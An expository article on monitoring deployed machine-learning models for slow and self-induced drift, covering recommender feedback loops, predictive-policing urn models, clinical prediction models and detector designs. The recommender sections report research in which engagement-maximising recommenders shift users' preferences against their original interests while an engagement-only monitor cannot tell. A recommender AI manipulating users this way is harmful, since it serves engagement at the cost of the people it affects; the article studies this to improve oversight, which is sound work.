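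Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated in 80 to 90 percent of rounds in three of five runs, even without a population to select from. Because the agent mostly repeats its last move, cooperation usually follows cooperation and so looks more rewarding than it is.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which compared 20 learners every 10 steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, users' interests changed more, and the mix of users shifted sooner. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

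The simulation was designed to include the shift, so the experiment shows only that a training method can speed it up. The extra shift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60 percent, while weaker learners caused less shift with population-based training than without it. The pattern depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests. Still, an operator who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the version that changed its users more.

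In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured changes in preferences directly. They simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle and who gradually adopt preferences that promise more enjoyment from the content they expect to see. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement with reinforcement learning. They then valued the items users chose separately by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if shown random content.

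| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender does best on the measure that a company can observe, but its items have slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The third recommender, trained on the sum of all three values, gets about 30 percent less engagement than the second but does far better on the other two measures.

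Carroll and colleagues chose the simulated users so that a recommender could gain from manipulating them, and they warn that real users may respond differently. The initial preferences are also a crude standard, since people change their tastes for good reasons. Still, the results show that engagement and the users' original interests can move in opposite directions, which a monitor that tracks only engagement can't detect.

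### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the officer goes that day. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

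If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols settles at a random value, not necessarily one half, whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other, the share of patrols in the second area approaches 100 percent.

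The limit doesn't show how long this takes, which matters for monitoring. On the average path, the number of balls for the first area grows as the number for the second raised to the power 10/11. If the areas start with equal numbers, the second area's count must grow a millionfold before the first area's share falls to 22 percent. In any realistic period, the starting record and early luck matter more than a gap of one percentage point. Forgetting old records speeds up the feedback, because each new incident counts for more in a small record.

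Ensign and colleagues simulated larger gaps with data from Oakland. They estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day in the area with the most recorded incidents and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so patrols in proportion to crime would put 56.7 percent of officers in the first. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing in every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved towards sending all patrols to the first area. When residents' reports entered the record with the same weight as officers' discoveries, the first area's share still settled at the wrong value, but closer to 56.7 percent.

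The officers' findings would not raise an alarm, because an officer in the area with a rate of 11 percent finds crime on about 11 percent of visits, as expected. The mistake is about the other area, where officers collect less and less data.

### Warnings that change the outcomes

Clinical models are meant to influence outcomes, which makes any monitor that compares predictions with outcomes unreliable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians prevent the drop with fluids and drugs, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Suppose patients with a warning have a 30 percent risk without treatment, clinicians treat 80 percent of them, and treatment halves their risk. The observed rate would be 18 percent.

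*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation of this effect with a published model based on hospital records. In the simulation, patients whom the model flagged received treatment, which prevented some of their bad outcomes. The model's measured performance fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its real ability to predict had not changed. A hospital might therefore abandon a model that was helping to prevent bad outcomes.

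The same effect can hide outside drift. If clinicians slowly come to trust the warnings, the share of flagged patients they treat might rise from zero to 80 percent over two years. If the risk without treatment rises from 30 to 50 percent over the same period, the observed rate is 30 percent at both the start and the end.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can also harm patients while its measured performance improves. In their example, a medical centre uses predicted survival to decide which patients with late-stage cancer get palliative radiotherapy. Until then, everyone has had it. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions and lose the treatment, but those tumours respond best to radiation.

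Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Half of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy, but only 30 percent do without it, while 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months. If patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting radiotherapy, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the gap between the two groups' survival rates widens.

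A change in AUC can therefore indicate harm or benefit, depending on how clinicians treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a model with one yes-or-no characteristic, assuming that the mix of patients stays the same and that clinicians previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Model's prediction and use | Earlier practice | AUC rises after launch | AUC falls after launch |
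|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to do well | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example at first, because the model predicts 50 percent survival for patients of whom 30 percent survive. If the centre then recalibrates the model, its new prediction of 30 percent is correct, but only because those patients no longer get the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes.

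### Comparing within the same state and action

When a policy change may have altered which situations an agent meets, the monitor can compare outcomes separately for each state and action. For the delivery robot, it would track one failure rate for the lobby and another for the dock. It would then raise an alarm if the dock's failure rate rose, but not if the robot only switched routes.

Sparse observation delays detection. If an agent spreads its time evenly over 100 combinations of state and action, and the error rate climbs by 0.0001 per step in only one of them, the coin's delay of 870 steps grows to about 4,800, including the effect of a higher threshold to allow for 100 separate tests. If all combinations drift together, the monitor can combine their evidence and recover most of the lost speed, but it still gets no data on combinations that the agent avoids.

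This comparison also doesn't show what caused a change. If users click more often on the same item in the same situation, their tastes may have changed because of the recommender or for some other reason. The recorded state may also omit relevant factors, such as a user's mood or a clinician's impression of a patient.

A clinical model's predictions can affect who gets treated. In the hospital readmissions example in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), patients with a high predicted risk are more likely to get follow-up care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) develops a CUSUM for such settings, with limits that adapt over time, and applies it to a risk calculator for nausea after surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic. Monitors can restrict the comparison of predictions with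 outcomes to untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment hasn't altered. But clinicians had reasons for not treating those patients. If those reasons change and don't appear in the records, the untreated group changes too, and the comparison fails.

Feng and colleagues also simulated how excessive trust in a model can delay detection. If clinicians treat 90 percent of flagged patients, only the untreated tenth provide evidence about the model's predictions for that group. The earlier delay formula then implies that a sudden jump in risk takes ten times as long to detect and a steady climb takes 2.2 times as long.

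### Random decisions and groups never exposed

An agent can make a small share of its decisions at random to keep collecting data about actions it would otherwise avoid. If the robot chooses its route at random on 2 percent of trips, it uses the dock on at least 1 percent. The operator knows these probabilities and can use them to correct for the agent's choices, for example by weighting each observation by the inverse of its probability.

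Ensign and colleagues propose a version of this for policing. The system discards each crime record from an officer's patrol with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to that area. If 90 percent of patrols go to one of two areas, it drops 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other. In their simulations, the urn model approached the correct shares with this filter. When they applied the same filter to the input data of a simulated version of the commercial system PredPol, its predictions fluctuated around the correct value.

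The filter discards most of the data when patrols are uneven. With equal crime rates and a 90 to 10 split of patrols, it keeps only 18 percent of the incidents. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may not work otherwise.

Random decisions correct for selection but don't reveal slow influence on a person. If one in 20 items a recommender shows is random, the other 19 still shift the user's taste, and the user's responses to the random items reflect a taste that has already changed. Detecting this shift requires a comparison with people the system has never influenced. Before launch, a company could choose a group of users at random to see unpersonalised content, and later offer the same item to them and to the users who get recommendations. Outside changes affect both groups, so a difference in their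 responses points to the recommender.

In the recommender example, exposed users would click on the item with probability 0.62 after 500 showings and 0.67 after 2,000, compared with 0.60 in the unexposed group. If the exposed group is very large, the company needs about 5,700 unexposed users for the difference to reach three standard deviations after 500 showings, and about 400 after 2,000. Detecting slow influence therefore requires either a large unexposed group or a long wait. The unexposed users get a poorer service in the meantime, and in medicine withholding a useful model may be unethical.

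The comparison weakens if the groups influence each other. Exposed users may share items with unexposed ones, and a traffic forecast changes the roads even for drivers who never use it. Companies can instead compare regions or hospitals that have the system with ones that don't. Because these places also differ in other ways, companies can only compare how much each has changed since launch, and this works only if the places would otherwise have changed alike.

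Instead of observing a group of real people, Carroll and colleagues train a model of the users on past interactions and simulate how they would develop if shown random content. This is cheaper and can be done before launch, but it depends on how well the model predicts people. For the long-term recommender, the model predicted a value of 1.28, judged by users' initial preferences, when the true value was −0.08. The model understated the harm, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly. Random content also influences users, but Carroll and colleagues accept it as an approximation to having no recommender.

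### Deliberately switching the predictions

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection to distinguish self-induced drift from other drift. It replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. In the simplest case, it predicts one class for low values of a feature and the other for high values, and swaps the classes after every 1,000 cases. If predictions influence the data, cases in a region become more or less common depending on the class predicted there. Drift from other causes should not follow the swaps.

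For each period of 1,000 cases, the method compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how much more common each class has become. It then tests whether this change differs between correctly and incorrectly predicted cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran it on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, repeating each setting 50 times.

The method usually found strong influence but had trouble finding weak influence. Longer periods between swaps helped because the influence had more time to build up. In an experiment in which correct predictions made cases rarer, the detection rate was 100 percent at a strength of 0.01, 50 percent at 0.001 and 4 percent at 0.0001. With no influence at all, it was 10 percent, so an alarm at the weakest strength was no evidence of influence. Across all experiments, false detections occurred in up to 20 percent of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues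 consider this promising, but it is far above the 1 percent level they had set for the test.

Outside drift, whether sudden or incremental, caused few extra false alarms in their tests. However, the method failed when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. They say it could also fail under incremental drift if a cluster of cases happens to move from one region to the other within a period.

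The method's most serious limit is timing. Its detection rate fell from 100 to 58 percent when the ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4 percent when the classifier handled half, because the classifier quickly pushed the stream into a stable state where the data no longer changed. A finer pattern restored the rate to 100 percent with a quarter of the cases, but only to 12 percent with half. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that detection has to happen before the model reaches a stable state. They suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

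Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known self-induced drift, so they added artificial influence to three real datasets. Their method worked almost perfectly on water quality and loan applications, except at the weakest strength of influence. It detected nothing in card payments, where only 0.172 percent of cases were fraudulent. The method also requires making wrong predictions on purpose. A music service might accept that for a few weeks, but a bank would have to turn away good customers and a hospital would have to mislead clinicians. The researchers say such settings would need another method.

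## Which monitoring designs catch slow drift, and what do they cost?

Slow drift stays hidden when a moving reference, a bounded window, a tolerance or absorption keeps evidence from building up. No single design removes all four causes. The table assumes that labels arrive and that the launch record is reliable.

| Design | Moving reference | Bounded window | Tolerance | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
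| Fixed limit on harm | removed | removed | remains, as a stated margin | remains |
| Frozen copy of the model | depends on the detector | depends on the detector | depends on the detector | removed |
| Record of accumulated updates | removed | partly removed | remains, as a limit on movement | removed |
| Windows of many lengths, anchored reference | removed | removed up to the longest window | removed | remains |
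| Trend detector with a known starting level | removed | removed | removed | remains |
| Scheduled check against the launch record | removed | remains, as the sample size | removed | remains |

### A fixed limit on harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, anchor the reference at deployment and raise an alarm only if the model has become worse by more than a margin that the user chooses. Their test works as follows:

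1. Before launch, it measures the error rate on a labelled holdout sample and calculates an upper bound on the true rate.
2. After launch, it averages all errors so far and calculates a lower bound on the true average since launch.
3. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the margin.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. An operator can therefore check after every prediction while keeping the chance of ever getting a false alarm below δ. The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded loss, such as an error counted as 0 or 1, but it holds for any shape of drift.

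In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 holdout cases and a margin of 0.05, and the uncertainty about the original error rate was about 0.025. For the coin with a 0.20 chance of error, the alarm line would then be 0.20 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.275. If the lower bound lies three standard errors below the running average and the climb starts at launch, the average path gives these delays:

| Drift rate per step | Steps to the alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Excess errors by then |
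|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,100 | 0.41 | 220 |
| 0.00001 | 17,100 | 0.37 | 1,460 |
| 0.000001 | 157,000 | 0.36 | 12,300 |

A detector that accumulates all evidence against the old error rate needs only 870 to 18,800 steps. At the slower drift rates, most of the difference comes from the margin. At the slowest drift rate, the average error rate since launch doesn't pass 0.25 until step 100,000, after 5,000 excess errors that the user has agreed to accept. The other 57,000 steps come from statistical uncertainty, and a holdout sample of 10,000 cases would cut them to about 23,000.

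Averaging over the whole period since launch also dilutes a late rise, as in DDM. If a model makes 100,000 predictions with an error rate of 0.20 and the rate then jumps to 0.40, the alarm takes another 64,000 steps. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to Lorden, starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. With δ = 0.00001 for each test, false alarms come at least 100,000 steps apart on average, and the jump triggers an alarm after roughly 400 steps. However, the number of parallel tests keeps growing. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

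The same kind of limit suits a model that keeps learning. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, compare the average error of all successive versions with the error rate of the original model. After retraining, the original error rate is useless as a sign of change, but it remains a valid standard of acceptable performance. If the updates absorb the drift and keep errors low, however, the test raises no alarm, however large the drift.

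### A frozen copy beside the live model

To recover the evidence of drift that the live model absorbs, an operator can keep a copy of the model as it was at launch, run it on the same cases and feed its errors to a detector. The organisation still acts on the live model's predictions, so it avoids the accuracy loss of the static forest. In the sensor example, the frozen estimate triggers an alarm after 7,500 steps.

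Running both models also allows a paired comparison, which needs fewer cases because chance affects both models in much the same way. Suppose the frozen copy errs on 22 percent of cases and the live model on 20 percent, and exactly one of them is wrong in 4 percent of cases. A case-by-case comparison reaches the usual 6.9 units of evidence after about 1,400 cases, while comparing the frozen copy's errors with a known rate of 20 percent takes about 5,500.

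However, a paired comparison of the live model and its frozen copy misses any change that hurts both equally, such as noisier readings. The live model can also outperform the frozen copy without any drift, because it has learned from more examples. Both problems are reasons to also test the frozen copy against its error rate at launch.

*Black-Mamba* (2026) compares a frozen forecasting model with two versions that adapt during use, which gives some idea of what a frozen copy reveals. On most real benchmark series the three performed almost identically, and the paper's diagnostics found material drift in only two datasets, Exchange Rate and Traffic. On synthetic series with drift built in, both adaptive versions did much better than the frozen one. These results are average losses over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how soon a monitor would have detected the gap.

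Some systems run a second model so that they can validate updates before using them. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a framework for digital twins, computer models that track a physical system as it operates. A live and an idle model run in parallel, and an updated version affects decisions only after validation. This protects against a bad update, but if the validation data come from the same recent stream as the training data, a series of small updates can each pass validation while together changing the model substantially. Keeping the launch version as a third model for comparison would expose that cumulative change.

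Running a frozen copy doubles the computation needed for predictions, which matters for a large model. An operator can run it on a random tenth of cases instead, but a steady climb then takes 2.2 times as long to detect. After a deliberate retraining, the old copy should keep running alongside a new one, or the reference changes with every release. A frozen copy also can't show whether the system itself caused the drift. Finding that out requires a group of people whom the system doesn't affect.

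Slowing the model's adaptation preserves some evidence of drift and takes fewer resources. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, the Page–Hinkley test found no drifts in the simulated price series when the adaptive forest's internal detectors checked for change at every step. When they checked only at every 32nd step, the test reached F1 scores between 0.56 and 0.68. Checking less often is unlikely to help with slow drift, because the forest's leaves still learn from every example.

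### A record of how far the updates have gone

An operator can also monitor the updates themselves. For the sensor model, this means comparing the current estimate with its value at launch. After 100,000 steps the estimate has moved by 0.999. A limit of 0.3, well above the shift of about 0.07 that noise alone typically causes, would trigger an alarm after about 30,000 steps.

The record should measure net movement. The sizes of all the updates add up to about 800 over the same period, but nearly all of that is noise, which would hide the drift.

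A frozen copy needs only 7,500 steps because it uses every reading since launch, while the current estimate reflects only the most recent few hundred. A complete log of updates would remove this advantage. Each update equals the learning rate times the difference between the reading and the estimate, so an engineer can work out every reading from the log. This works only for very simple models. In a large model, many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions, so the weights can move far with little change in behaviour. For such a model, an operator can store a fixed set of test inputs and count how often the current answers differ from those at launch, which requires no labels.

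Thresholds and prediction ranges are easier to track. In the earlier example of adaptive conformal prediction, an alarm set at 25 percent extra width would go off near step 76,000, when the forecasts are off by 0.76 standard deviations. The alarm comes late because small forecast errors widen the ranges very little, but the extra width directly measures how much less useful the predictions have become.

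The hospital that resets its model's intercept every year needs only a log of the intercepts to catch the drift. By the fourth reset, the intercept would be about 0.8 above its launch value, a difference of more than three standard errors. Keeping the log takes almost no effort.

The software for the forest in *The Blind Spot Paradox* keeps a similar record by counting tree replacements. In tests with an outer threshold of 25, the first replacement came before the external alarm in 88 percent of runs. But the count is a poor measure of slow drift, because the forest would replace about 60 trees in 10,000 steps even without drift, and most absorption happens in the leaves, which the counter doesn't cover.

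*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, computed before an update. The gradient gives the direction in which new data would move each parameter, so it can attribute drift to particular parameters. For a well-fitted model the gradients average zero, while steady drift pushes them in a consistent direction. If the model keeps updating, each gradient stays as small as the remaining gap between the model and the data, so detecting the drift requires summing the gradients since launch.

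None of these records shows whether the updates were right. Slowly corrupted labels move a model as surely as real change does.

### Many window lengths at once

An operator who doesn't know the speed of the drift can run windows of many lengths side by side and test each window's average against the anchored error rate. Doubling the length from 100 to 102,400 takes 11 windows. If the error rate climbs steadily, the best window covers the latest two thirds of the time since the drift began. At least one of the 11 windows holds at least 91 percent as much evidence as the best window, so detection takes at most 3 percent longer.

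Testing 11 windows instead of one requires more evidence for each alarm, which adds about another 10 percent to the number of steps. In total, the bank of windows needs less than 20 percent more steps than a detector that knows the slope and the starting time. For the coin, the bank needs about 1,030 steps at r = 0.0001 and 22,200 at r = 0.000001. These figures come from the delay formula, and testing at every step over a long run would require a higher threshold.

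CUSUM already considers every possible starting point because, as Xie and colleagues explain, its running total equals the largest sum of evidence over all of them. But each CUSUM assumes one size of change, which determines its tolerance. The windows avoid this weakness because the long ones can detect a small rise and the short ones react to a large one. Several CUSUMs with different tolerances would achieve much the same with less memory.

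The anchored reference matters as much as the range of window lengths, because a bank that compared only neighbouring windows would still miss any drift below a certain speed.

### Detectors that expect a trend

Most detectors look for a jump between two stable states. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) instead assumes that the monitored quantity is either stable or moving at a steady rate, and detects when movement starts or stops. The method maintains 2,000 candidate histories, discarding those that fit new readings badly and copying those that fit well. It raises an alarm when the odds of a change, estimated from these candidates, exceed a threshold.

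Browne tested it on 225 readings with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean stayed at 1 for 25 steps, fell by 0.002 per step for the next 100, and then stayed at 0.8. Browne compared it with two other methods. One used the same type of inference but assumed a jump from 1 to 0.8. The other was Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection, a standard method that estimates the new level from the data. The table gives average delays over 30 runs at two alarm thresholds.

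| Method | Threshold | Steps to detect the start | Steps to detect the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| Trend model | 99 | 23 | 36 |
| Jump model | 19 | 60 | never detected |
| Jump model | 99 | 65 | never detected |
| Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection | 19 | 53 | never detected |
| Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection | 99 | 61 | never detected |

The earlier delay law predicts 22 and 26 steps for the start of the drift at these two thresholds, so the trend model performs about as well as theory allows. It raised one false alarm in the 30 runs at the lower threshold and none at the higher one, while the competing methods raised none at either.

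The comparison exaggerates the benefit of modelling the slope. The jump model is given the final mean of 0.8, which slows detection because a reading counts as evidence of a jump only if it lies below 0.9, and the mean takes 50 steps to get there. In effect, the model has a tolerance of half the total change. Cao and colleagues, whose jump detector estimated the size of the change from the data, found only a small difference in delay. The clearer advantage of modelling the slope is detecting when the drift ends, because an operator can then retrain the monitored model once.

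Browne also helped the trend model considerably by giving it the starting mean, the noise and the drift rate to within 10 percent. Wider ranges for the rate lengthened the delay but otherwise barely changed the results. If the model allowed the mean to wander too much at random, it could no longer distinguish drift from stability. The tested drift moved the mean by 0.04 standard deviations per step, 160 times as fast relative to the noise as the coin at r = 0.0001. The experiment doesn't show whether 2,000 candidate histories would be enough for a drift that takes 20,000 steps to become visible.

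Browne warns that methods which learn the normal state as they run can gradually lose it, because they tune it to the early part of the drift. EWMAD-DT, a detector that Wang and colleagues built for regression models, has this weakness. It compares each absolute prediction error with the average since the last reset, smooths the differences and raises an alarm when they exceed a fixed multiple of that average. It then labels the drift as abrupt or incremental by checking whether the average has recently been rising or falling.

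This label can help an operator choose a response, but it comes after the alarm, so it doesn't speed up detection. The threshold also rises with the errors. If the multiple is 0.2, for example, the typical error has to grow by about half before the average path triggers an alarm, whether that takes a thousand steps or a million. The "incremental" drifts in their tests were too short to provide much evidence about slow drift.

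### Schedules that wait for no alarm

A scheduled refresh retrains the model at fixed intervals, so none of the four causes can delay it. Gower-Winter and colleagues list simple resets and retraining among the ways to adapt a model without a detector. In Dasari's experiments, fixed schedules did better on average than retraining on ADWIN alarms. Fixed schedules use computing time and fresh labels even when nothing has changed. They also adapt the model to drift without reporting it, so an organisation that wants to know whether the world has changed needs a frozen copy of the model or a log of updates as well.

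A scheduled check measures the model's error rate on a fresh labelled sample, for example every three months, without changing the model. Each result must be compared with the error rate at launch, not the previous quarter's. If the launch error rate was 0.20 and an alarm requires a rise of three standard errors, a sample of 3,600 cases has about an even chance of detecting a rise to 0.22. Detecting it 95 percent of the time takes about 9,000 cases. Unlike a cumulative detector, the check does not use evidence from earlier samples unless the operator pools them.

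Repeated checks also produce more false alarms than a single test. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per check, 20 independent quarterly checks have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm over five years. Lowering the rate to 0.25 percent per check reduces that chance to about 5 percent.

The problem is worse if the operator repeats an ordinary test on a growing dataset. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a bound that should fail 10 percent of the time. It failed at that rate when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly exceeded 10 percent. A standard correction for multiple tests controls the false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect, because it doesn't account for how much data successive tests share. Confidence sequences avoid most of this loss of sensitivity.

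### What if the change doesn't matter?

With an anchored reference and enough data, any lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. This is a drawback because customers' habits, sensor readings and the mix of patients are never quite what they were at launch. A service that makes a million predictions a day would detect a rise in its error rate from 0.200 to 0.201 within about two days. An operator who gets such alarms will soon ignore them, so a moving reference or a tolerance can look like the sensible choice.

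Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should test for harm to the model's performance instead of any change in the data. In their example, a classifier sorts cases into two well-separated groups, and the larger group shrinks from 70 to 30 percent of cases. A monitor that looks for any change would raise an alarm, although the classifier still works well.

They also took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on several distorted versions, using a margin of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits' position consistently did harm, though a human would arguably find it the mildest distortion. For colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of the model's prediction sets by more than the 5 points allowed. A person could not have guessed from the images which changes mattered, which is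 a good reason to measure the harm directly.

The harm test still has a tolerance. If the limit is 0.25, an error rate that settles at 0.24 never triggers an alarm, however many excess errors it causes. Someone has to choose and justify this limit, whereas the tolerance in a CUSUM is often a default setting. A bank might accept one extra error per hundred card checks but not per hundred of its largest transfers, so it could set a separate limit for each.

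The reply assumes that harm can be measured, which usually requires labels. Late labels are the smaller problem, because they delay the alarm by the time they take to arrive, and during slow drift the error rate rises little in that time. At r = 0.000001, a delay of 10,000 steps adds 0.01 to the error rate at the alarm.

When few true labels arrive, a second model can label the remaining cases, and the true labels can be used to correct its average error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The correction keeps the risk estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor. They had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, and allowed a high false-alarm probability of 0.25.

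In one experiment, a classifier had to recognise images with slowly increasing noise, and its average error passed the limit at step 600. The method with the extra labelling model raised an alarm at about step 760, a test that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800, and a monitor without any labels never did. In another experiment, a small language model started receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The method with the labelling model raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test with only labelled cases at about step 530. The labelling model thus shortened the delay by between an eighth and a fifth. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 461 with GPT-4.1, compared with step 528 with the weakest model tested.

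Schirmer and colleagues designed the label-free monitor that raised no alarm in the first experiment. It counts how often the model gives its top answer a low probability and converts this into a lower bound on the error rate. In their own tests on images with gradually increasing noise, this bound closely followed one calculated from true labels. The monitor correctly raised no alarm on satellite images, where the error rose steadily but remained within the limit. It did raise an alarm when an overly high learning rate made a model assign every image to the same class.

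The bound holds only under an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, and checking that assumption requires labels. Uncertainty also worked poorly for models that adapt only their last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues used a different signal for those models. They acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

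Their monitor, like any that sees only inputs, also misses drift that changes the right answers but not the inputs, as with the fraudsters whose payments look ordinary. The assumption and the guarantee against false alarms can still hold when this happens, so checking them would not reveal the miss.

Labelling a small random sample is then the only reliable way to keep measuring harm. It needs relatively few labels because the delay in detecting a steady climb grows only with the cube root of the sampling gap. For the coin at r = 0.000001, checking one prediction in a hundred instead of every prediction increases the delay from 18,800 steps to about 87,000. This reduces the number of labels from 18,800 to 870 but increases the number of excess errors from 176 to about 3,800.
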